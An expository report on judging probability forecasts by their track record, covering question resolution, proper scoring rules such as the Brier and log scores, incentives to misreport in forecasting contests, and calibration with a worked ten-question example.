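# Checking probability forecasts by their track record: scoring rules, calibration and sample size

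## Why a single probability forecast cannot be checked

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0% to 100%, when the forecaster does not yet know the outcome. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, doctors give them for the risk of a disease, and bookmakers' odds imply them for football matches. People who act on these forecasts want to know whether they are any good. But if the forecast is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, it will either rain or stay dry, and neither result can show whether 70% was the right probability.

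The forecasts come from many sources. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a forecast. AI forecasting systems are language models, often with a search tool. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for these systems, gives the model a question, the rules for settling it and a date to treat as today, and the model returns a probability.

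### A proof and a forecast

Mathematicians can hold their claims to a much stricter standard. With a proof assistant, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that the result is the same on every machine that runs the same software. In Lean, one of these proof assistants, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and they do not appear if the proof has a gap.

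The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and found that intermediate claims made 40% of them larger, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. This clutter does not make a proof invalid. A proof whose author may be trying to deceive can still be handled. Lean's manual recommends writing the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, building the submitted proof in isolation and replaying it through independent checkers.

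A proof assistant's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements" (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). People must check the statements themselves, because a flawless proof may establish something other than what its author meant to claim. Forecasting has the same weakness, since a question's wording may not match what its writer meant to ask.

In May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Obama told an interviewer that beforehand it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, lists the remark among his examples and asks how anyone might measure the quality of such a forecast. Bin Laden was there, but that does not make 55% correct, because an adviser who had said 95% could point to the same fact. So could one who had said 30%, since events with a 30% chance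 often happen. The outcome refuted only a forecast of 0%, and would have refuted one of 100% if the house had been empty.

The outcome does give some evidence about which forecast was better. Bin Laden's presence was about 1.7 times as probable on the 95% forecast as on the 55% one, so it weakly favours the adviser who said 95%. The evidence can be stronger when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 50%, it was fifty times as probable on the second forecast, which is strong evidence against the first. But the first forecaster may still have been right about the odds and unlucky. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which describes a system for forecasting heavy rain, draws the usual conclusion that a forecast can be called strictly correct or incorrect only if it was 0% or 100%, and that judging the system takes many cases.

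We cannot check a forecast by comparing it with the event's true probability because, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes, true probabilities are unknown. Anyone who doubts that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on a given face can roll it a few thousand times, but nobody can repeat the raid in Pakistan. Some people interpret a one-off probability as a frequency over imagined re-runs of the whole history of the world. Dawid finds this closer to science fiction than to science, and adds that we can make no practical use of repetitions that we can never observe.

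A more practical proposal is to look at similar cases. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same faulty gene, but her doctors could also have considered her age, family history or anything else on file, and each choice of what counts as similar may give a different number. Adding detail does not obviously help. Dawid observes that the group of matching women shrinks with every detail until it contains only the patient herself.

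Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, concludes from cases like this that a probability is never a property of the event. On his account it is the output of a method, which first reduces the situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. Some philosophers disagree and believe in objective chances, but even if they are right, two forecasters who know different things can give different numbers for the same event without either having made a mistake. According to Dawid, if both forecasters make good use of what they know, the better informed one's forecasts will average 40% over the days when the less informed one says 40%, though she may say 10% on some of those days and 80% on others. Somebody who knew enough about the molecules in a coin and the thumb that tosses it might say 0% or 100% every time.

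If an event happens, a forecast of 60% was in one sense better than a forecast of 40%, and scoring rules measure how much better. Höltgen argues that we can rank two forecasts of one event in hindsight without learning which forecasting method to trust. By the same standard, the best forecast for every event that happened was 100%, and no one has a method for producing those forecasts in advance.

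### The life of a question

Checking many forecasts together requires questions with clear answers, which take care to write. The question "Is this country's economy heading for trouble?" is too vague for any outcome to settle. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test": could a person who could see the future say definitively whether the thing had happened? "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test. The guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

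So the worry about the economy becomes the question "Will the country's central bank cut its main interest rate by 31 December 2025?" The resolution criteria, the rules for how and when the question is answered, must then specify which rate counts and which published source decides the answer. They should also cover awkward cases, such as a cut that the bank announces in December and applies in January, or a source that stops publishing. The criteria define the question as a formal statement defines a theorem, and a mistake in them is just as serious. *Forecast-Dojo* warns its AI forecasters that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however sound its reasoning.

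On 21 October a forecaster answers 70%. She may change her forecast until Metaculus closes the question, and she learns the outcome about ten weeks after her first answer. Other questions take far longer. *What will be the sentiment of Metaculus users* (isinlor, 2020), which asked for a value rather than a yes or no, opened in April 2020 and was resolved in January 2023. The GDP question could resolve yes in any year, but it cannot resolve no until 2050.

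Resolution is the step at which somebody compares a question's criteria with what happened and records the answer. (Statisticians also use the word for a forecaster's ability to separate events that happen from events that do not, which is more clearly called "discrimination".) On Metaculus, only staff resolve questions, and the site normally rejects questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. A question is annulled and dropped from the record if its criteria turn out not to give an answer.

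The interest-rate question uses the dates of a real exercise, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote 1,499 questions around the end of September 2025, all due to resolve by the end of the year. In January, other language models looked up the answers, resolving 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulling five. An expert forecaster then resolved a random hundred by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and disagreed with the models on four. Two of the models' answers were plainly wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. From this sample the researchers estimate an error rate of about 5%, with an uncertainty range from under 2% to almost 10%.

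That is a respectable figure, and human platforms have problems too (Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions). Still, some recorded outcomes are wrong, so a forecaster who said 97% and was right may be scored as if she were wrong. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses a language model to settle questions, tries to limit such errors by instructing the model to declare a question unresolvable whenever the evidence is indirect, conflicting or ambiguous. This leaves fewer questions, and they may be more clear-cut than real-world questions in general.

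Each resolved question leaves a row of data. For example, a dataset of Metaculus questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, stores each question's wording and criteria, its opening, closing and resolution dates, the number of forecasters, and the outcome as 0 or 1. A forecaster's track record pairs her probabilities with the outcomes for a whole set of resolved questions. If the bank did cut its rate, her record will include a forecast of 70% with an outcome of 1.

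Interpreting a track record also requires knowing the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved came out yes, and they report a similar figure, about 30%, for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Someone who knew only that figure could answer 30% to every question and have a track record that looked reasonable.

### What a record can and cannot show

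A weather forecaster in Chicago issued 2,820 twelve-hour rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. These forecasts can be checked together by taking all the occasions on which the forecast was 30%, counting how often it rained, and doing the same at every other level. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), which uses this record as a model for testing banks' estimates of risk, finds that the frequencies match the forecasts so well that nobody could doubt the forecaster was doing a good job. It also states that nothing can be asserted about the accuracy of the forecast on any particular day.

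The two judgements are compatible because they are about different things. The record is evidence about the forecaster. Dawid imagines having to give the probability that a prisoner up for parole, whom he calls Cain, will commit a violent act if released. If Dawid's earlier forecasts were out of line with what happened, the parole board is entitled to discount his number for Cain. If they passed a suitable set of tests, the board may have "some limited confidence" in it.

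Höltgen treats the forecasts already checked as a random sample from a large stock of forecasts by the same method. Suppose the probabilities in the whole stock are 20 percentage points too high on average. The chance that a sample of 200 shows an average error below 5 points is then at most about 10%, and for a sample of 500 it is at most 0.4%. A bad method will therefore seldom produce a long good record by luck, and a good record gives some reason to rely on the next forecast too.

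The argument depends on the sample being random, so the next question has to be the sort that the record contains. Höltgen says that whether this is a sensible model depends on whether there is reason to think the sample is unbiased. Thousands of good rain forecasts, for example, are poor evidence about the same forecaster's coup forecasts. He also suggests more caution in relying on the argument when someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, than in everyday cases where many decisions have similar stakes.

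More data would not make it possible to check a single forecast. Dawid reports a theorem about two forecasters who work from the same information and whose forecasts match the observed frequencies however one uses that information to select the cases. In the long run, their forecasts must converge. But the theorem does not identify the right probability for each case, because it concerns only the limit. One can usually change any finite number of the forecasts, including Cain's, and the infinite record will still match the observed frequencies.

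### Ten questions and three forecasters

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster A gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. B gives 50% to all ten. C gives 99% where A gives 80%, and 1% where A gives 20%.

| Questions | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | happened | 80% | 50% | 99% |
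| 5 | did not happen | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | happened | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 to 10 | did not happen | 20% | 50% | 1% |

No single row of the table proves a forecaster wrong. On question 5, A and C both thought the actual outcome was the less likely one, but either can reply that unlikely things happen. The totals don't show who forecast better either, because each forecaster's ten probabilities add up to five, the number of events that happened.

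Taken together, the rows count more heavily against C. If the questions were independent, two or more upsets in ten would occur about 0.4% of the time if C's probabilities were right, and about 62% of the time if A's were. B made no identifiable mistake, but told us nothing beyond the base rate. A scores best on both of the scoring rules in common use, but the two rules rank B and C in opposite orders.

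How should one score forecasts, if reasonable rules can rank the same forecasters differently? And how many questions does it take before a lead like A's reflects skill? In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls winning his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, over 64 matches, by a margin so thin that he attributes it to luck. For many decisions, the most important question is how much a good record on ordinary events should count when the forecast is about something that happens once in a century or has never happened.

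## How proper scoring rules score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In this report, the number is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster's score on a set of questions is her average loss.

The linear score penalizes a forecaster by the probability she did not give to what happened. If she says there is a 70% chance of rain, her penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. If she believes that figure and reports it, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100% instead, her penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected penalty is only 0.30. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not gets the lowest expected penalty by claiming to be certain of it.

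In the ten-question example, the linear score rewards overconfidence. Forecaster C, who gave 99% where A gave 80%, has the best score at 0.206, ahead of A at 0.320 and B, who always said 50%, at 0.500. Rounding C's forecasts to 100% and 0% would improve the score further, to 0.200. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in forecasts of a quantity and reject the linear score despite its intuitive appeal.

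A scoring rule is proper if, whatever probability a forecaster believes, reporting it minimizes her expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a higher expected loss. A rule that gave every forecast a loss of 0.3 would be proper but useless. The zero-one score, which checks only whether the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 99% has the same expected loss if she reports 51%.

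The expected loss here is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster believes. The definition therefore works even for people who deny that one-off events have true probabilities. People who think such events do have true probabilities can use those as the weights in the same algebra.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes (or the true one) and q the probability that she reports. She loses (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is

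p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is the penalty for reporting a probability q that differs from p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If she believes an event has probability p and states q, her expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. Her expected loss therefore rises as q moves away from p in either direction, so the log score is strictly proper too.

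For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected losses are:

| She reports | Linear | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. The log score goes back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Some authors use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores exactly twice as large. Under that version, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25, and a good record can look bad to someone used to the other scale.

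MacKay explains a close connection between the log score and gambling. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin, as if heads had a 50% chance, and a gambler knows that the chance is 60%. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she bets 20% of it on heads each time, a strategy called Kelly betting. If heads comes up, her money grows by a factor of 1.2. Her log loss is 0.511 and the bookmaker's is 0.693, and the difference, 0.182, is the logarithm of 1.2. On this reading, the infinite loss in the table is fair, because it corresponds to a gambler who bet everything on the wrong outcome.

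### Scoring the ten questions

A gave 80% or 20% each time and was on the wrong side in two of ten forecasts. Under the Brier score, A's penalty is 0.04 for each of the eight forecasts on the correct side and 0.64 for each miss. C's penalty is almost zero for each forecast on the correct side and 0.98 for each miss. Under the log score, the penalty for each miss is 1.61 for A and 4.61 for C.

| Forecaster | Brier | Log |
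|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.196 | 0.929 |

A scores best under both rules. C beats B on the Brier score but loses to B on the log score, because the two rules differ in how heavily they can penalize a confident mistake. The Brier penalty on a single question is at most 1, so C's two confident mistakes add up to less than 2, while B's ten 50% forecasts add up to 2.5. The log score has no upper limit, and C's two mistakes add up to 9.2, compared with 6.9 for all of B's forecasts.

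C could be wrong up to about 25% of the time and still beat B under the Brier score, but only up to about 15% of the time under the log score. C was wrong 20% of the time, so C beats B under the Brier score but not under the log score.

Even if C went on being wrong on one question in five for a million questions, the two rules would still rank B and C in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that every proper rule ranks a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first in the long run. But different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data, and they see no way to avoid this.

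### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a single recipe produces them. Draw a smooth curve H over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with any shape that bends downwards like an arch. Then, for a report q and an outcome y of 1 or 0, set

loss = H(q) + (y − q) × H′(q),

where H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. Geometrically, this means drawing the straight line that touches the curve at q and reading off its height at the right-hand edge if the event happened, or at the left-hand edge if it did not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this picture may be the best way to think about proper scoring rules.

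The same picture shows why honest reporting minimizes expected loss. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from reporting q is the height at p of the line that touches the arch at q. The arch never rises above a line that touches it, so this height is at least H(p). Reporting p gives exactly H(p), because the line then touches the arch at p. For example, the arch H(q) = q(1 − q) gives a loss of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, which is the Brier score.

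The recipe also works backwards. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in p, and the lowest edge of a bundle of straight lines always has the arched shape. So every proper rule, leaving aside some technical exceptions, comes from a curve of this kind. (Authors who treat scores as rewards turn the picture upside down, which is why the literature speaks of convex functions.)

John McCarthy asserted the result in 1956, writing that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", but he left out the proofs, as *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) points out. Leonard Savage developed the idea in a 1971 paper on how to elicit people's probabilities, and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version that covers nearly any kind of forecast.

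The height of the arch at p is the expected loss of an honest forecaster who gives probability p. Because the arch curves downward, better information lowers the average expected loss. In Dawid's example, one forecaster says 40% on days when a better informed colleague sometimes says 10% and sometimes 80%. If both are right given what they know, the less informed forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.24 on those days. The colleague expects 0.09 on her 10% days and 0.16 on her 80% days, which averages 0.12. If the arch were a straight line, her extra knowledge would not lower her average expected loss.

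A third rule in common use, the spherical score, comes from the arch 1 − √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its loss is 1 minus the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). It gives A 0.175, C 0.198 and B 0.293, so it sides with the Brier score. MacKay compares the three rules by how sharply each arch bends, since the bend determines what a small error costs. Here is the expected cost of two mistakes, each of ten percentage points:

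| Mistake | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying 60% when 50% is right | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Saying 1% when 11% is right | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.006 |

The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally. The log score penalizes the second more than eight times as heavily as the first, and the spherical score penalizes it less than half as heavily. MacKay suggests the spherical score for finely balanced questions, such as telling slightly biased coins from fair ones.

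### Choosing a rule

It is a judgment call whether forecasting 1% instead of 11% is a small mistake. The best guide is how people will use the forecasts.

Suppose that an event would cost you 1 if it happened, and that you can insure against it for a price between 0 and 1. You should insure whenever the probability is above the price. Now follow B's and C's advice on the ten questions. If insurance costs 0.40, B's forecasts tell you to buy it every time, for a total of 4.0. C's forecasts tell you to buy it five times, and one of the events you left uninsured happens, for a total of 3.0. C is the better adviser. If insurance costs only 0.05, B's advice costs you 0.5 in all and C's costs 1.25, because C was so sure that five of the events would not happen that even cheap insurance seemed a waste. (A's advice costs 3.0 and 0.5, as good as the better of the two each time.)

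In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish published a theorem showing that every proper rule for yes-or-no questions, again leaving aside technical exceptions, adds up the losses from bad insurance decisions over all possible prices, with some weight on each price. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score weights all prices equally, while the log score gives a price c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a price of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as a price of 50%.

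So the log score is the better choice if the forecasts will guide cheap precautions against unlikely events, and the Brier score is better if the decisions are spread more evenly. A rule with other weights can put still more emphasis on the extremes. The Brier score is less sensitive to recording errors. If an outcome is recorded wrongly, a forecaster who said 99% has 4.6 added to their loss under the log score, which can decide a contest, but never more than 1 under the Brier score. The Brier score is also easier to work with, partly because it splits into components, one of which measures calibration.

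Both rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and that Metaculus uses the log score. An organiser should announce which rule she will use before the results come in, because otherwise supporters of B and supporters of C can each pick the rule that suits them.

### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible outcomes, the log and Brier scores can rank two forecasters differently on a single event. In MacKay's example, an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, one forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a Ghanaian win, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster has the better log score, 0.598 against 0.693, because they gave the actual result a higher probability. But the first has the better Brier score, 0.190 against 0.203 (in MacKay's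 halved version), because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the results that didn't happen. MacKay finds this rather unfair. With more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule, up to trivial changes, that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

When the forecast is of a number, though, it looks less attractive to ignore the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. If the temperature turns out to be 23 degrees, a forecaster who put all her probability on 22 did better, by ordinary standards, than one who put it all on 5, but the log score gives both an infinite loss.

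The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for near misses. It turns the forecast of a number into many yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the temperature will be at most 18 degrees, at most 18.1, and so on through every possible threshold, and adds up their Brier scores. If the forecast is a single number, the result is the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who says 20 when the answer is 23 loses 3. A forecaster who gives 18 and 24 equal chances has a Brier loss of 0.25 at every threshold between those two numbers, which comes to 1.5. Neither forecaster put any probability on 23, but the second loses less because she expressed her uncertainty by splitting her probability between values on either side of it.

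The log score has another weakness when the forecast is for a continuous quantity. It uses the forecast's density, meaning the probability per degree or per dollar, which can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough range. If the recorded answers are round figures, forecasters can raise their score by placing thin spikes of density on them. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a forecasting challenge at a workshop in Southampton in 2005.

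### Where honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe only if they want the lowest expected loss. Many forecasters want something else, such as a prize or a title.

MacKay admits that he departed from his calculated probabilities in the 2010 York football tournament, where players submitted their forecasts in rounds. With a few games to go, he was leading and his head of department was second. To stay ahead, he submitted more cautious probabilities, then noticed that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the head had been using all along. A leader who submits the same forecasts as the person in second place cannot be overtaken by that person. Players further down have the opposite incentive, because honest forecasts will probably leave them where they are, while a bold one might lift them to the top.

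After 2014 the department switched from the Brier score to the log score. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end of the tournament, and finished with an infinite loss. The log score is also proper, but only first place mattered, so for players who were out of the running an infinite loss was no worse than finishing fifth.

MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match. That keeps players from reacting to the standings, but it does not remove the problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins. One of them believes the event has an 80% chance and expects the other to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Saying 95% instead raises her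 chance of winning to 80% by her estimate, because she then wins if the event happens.

Witkowski and colleagues give a real example, quoting the winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data science contests. He said he had built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

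*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that the incentive to misreport probabilities in a competition need not fade as the number of questions grows. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, for example 90% for the likelier side, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats them under the Brier score as long as fewer than 30% of the events are upsets. If she reports 70%, her expected loss rises from 0.09 to 0.13, but she is more likely to win because she now beats them as long as fewer than 40% are upsets.

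However, hedging barely improves the chance of winning in this example. With 32 events, a binomial calculation gives the honest report about a 1 in 1,200 chance of failing to win, and the hedged one less than 1 in 100,000. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other. The theorem refutes the claim that long contests always make honesty the best policy, but it gives less reason to think that leaders in long contests will bother to hedge.

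Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a short contest, where the temptation to distort answers is larger. A forecaster who knew the true odds answered five numeric questions, competing against about thirty others for a place in the top three. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% with the best distortion of one answer, and 17.3% with the best distortion of two. Sempere and Lawsen picked these distortions as the best of many they tried, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller. With ten or more questions, the benefit of distorting one answer largely disappeared.

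Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly the best choice in every situation. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, and her chance rises or falls in proportion to how far her loss is below or above the others' average. Because her chance is linear in her loss, a proper scoring rule again makes honesty her best choice. Luck still plays a large part. If one of two forecasters says 90%, the other says 80% and the event happens, the first wins only 51.5% of the time. With many events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most of them. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

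Bonuses with a threshold cause trouble for the same reason as prizes. Suppose a weather service pays a bonus to every forecaster whose average Brier score for the year is below a set figure, and on the last day a forecaster needs a loss under 0.10 to qualify. She believes there is a 60% chance of rain. If she forecasts 60%, she loses at least 0.16 and gets no bonus. If she forecasts 70%, she loses 0.09 when it rains, so she has a 60% chance of the bonus. MacKay concludes that a bonus should be proportional to the score. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the title of superforecaster is also a bonus with a threshold, since in 2021 it went to roughly the top 2% of forecasters on Good Judgment Open.

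Even pay proportional to the score fully encourages honest forecasts only from people who don't mind risk. A forecaster who dislikes risk may move her answers toward 50%, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) deals with this by making the rule proper for the value the forecaster places on the money instead of for the money itself.

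Adjusting scores can sometimes give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. A skill score compares a forecaster's loss with that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate, and is normally calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the two. For a single event with a base rate of 10%, the reference forecast loses 0.81 if the event happens and only 0.01 if it does not, so the forecaster's own loss counts 81 times as heavily in the second case. If she believes the probability is 30%, she gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.5%. Gneiting and Raftery state that skill scores of this form are generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. They also cite the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who showed in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, because the reference's average loss then hardly depends on any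 one outcome.

Subtracting avoids the problem. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, subtracts the AI system's Brier score from the Brier score of the prediction market's price. The system cannot affect the market's score, so the difference is as proper as the Brier score.

The last way to improve a score without forecasting better is to choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. A's average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. If A knew that an event had a 60% chance, A's expected loss on it would be 0.24, so skipping the question would protect the average. An answer between 40% and 60% would make A's average worse whether or not the event happened.

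Scoring people relative to the crowd helps less than one would hope. If the crowd says 5% and you know the event will not happen, you can beat the crowd by at most 0.0025 on that question. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters typically lead by 0.05 or more, so answering would lower their average lead. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them rewards answering such questions, but it also rewards copying the crowd on every question, since the crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average. One of the two, then among the top fifty forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the site's top hundred within a few months just by copying the crowd.

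On many platforms, forecasters also choose when to answer, and the platform averages their scores over time. Sempere and Lawsen show that the version Good Judgment Open used in 2021 was improper. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. If it resolves yes, the first two weeks determine a forecaster's whole score. If it resolves no, those weeks count for only 2/52 of her score, and she can forecast 0% for the rest of the year because a yes is no longer possible. She therefore gets the best expected score by opening at 74%, even though she believes the probability is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found that the site's users started too high on one such question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. One question is thin evidence, and they doubt that anyone inflated the figure on purpose. But they note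 that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had the same fault.

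## What calibration shows, and how it can be achieved without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. A reliability diagram plots each probability she used on the horizontal axis and how often the events given that probability happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal.

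According to research cited in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), weather forecasters tend to come close to the diagonal. Pundits can be far from it. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Tetlock's summary of ten-year forecasts about politics and markets made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

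In the ten-question example, A's two points (20% and 80%) lie on the diagonal, and so does B's single point at 50%. C's points lie off it, because events that C put at 1% happened 20% of the time and events it put at 99% happened 80% of the time. A line through C's points is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Sort the N questions into groups that received the same forecast. Let group k have n_k questions, a forecast of q_k and an observed frequency of f_k, and let f be the frequency over all questions. Then

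Brier = (1/N) Σ n_k(q_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f),

or miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. To see why, take one group. Its average loss is f_k(1 − q_k)² + (1 − f_k)q_k², which equals (q_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k) by the algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper. Averaging the first term over the groups gives miscalibration. The average of f_k(1 − f_k) falls short of f(1 − f) by exactly the spread of the group frequencies around f, which is discrimination.

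| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's forecasts carry information about which events will happen. C separates the events as well as A does and scores worse only because its probabilities are too extreme. Someone with C's record could replace every 99% with 80% and every 1% with 20% to get A's forecasts. This kind of correction can't improve B's forecasts, because they don't separate the events.

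Discrimination depends only on how the forecaster groups the questions. A forecaster who said 20% whenever A said 80%, and 80% whenever A said 20%, would also have a discrimination of 0.09, but her miscalibration would be 0.36 and her Brier score 0.52. Her forecasts would be worse than useless if taken at face value, but subtracting each one from 100% would make them as good as A's.

Calibration is therefore most valuable to people who act on the numbers as stated. When insurance costs 0.05, following C's advice costs the client 1.25 over the ten questions. If she had read C's 1% as 20%, the rate at which those events happened, she would have insured every time and paid 0.5. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves in general that when forecasts are scored by the losses from a particular decision, the miscalibration is exactly what the client could have saved by reinterpreting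 each forecast level in hindsight.

They also show that the split works for every proper score, with miscalibration measured in that score's own terms. This explains why the Brier and log scores ranked C differently. Under the log score, C gains 0.193 over B from its grouping of the questions but loses 0.429 to miscalibration. Under the Brier score, C gains 0.09 from the same grouping and loses only 0.036.

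A slightly miscalibrated forecaster can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one. Foster and Vohra imagine weather that alternates forever between dry and wet days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day. She is miscalibrated, because it never rains when she says 10% and always rains when she says 90%, but her Brier score is only 0.01.

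### How much of it is luck

A record of moderate length gives only a rough estimate of calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 20 independent questions, and 70% is the correct probability each time. On average 14 of the events happen, but the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, and has about a 22% chance of falling below 60% or above 80%. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points takes 84 forecasts of 70%, and reducing it to 2 points takes 525.

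A's perfect calibration is partly luck too. Even if A's probabilities were correct, the frequencies in both groups would match them exactly only about 17% of the time.

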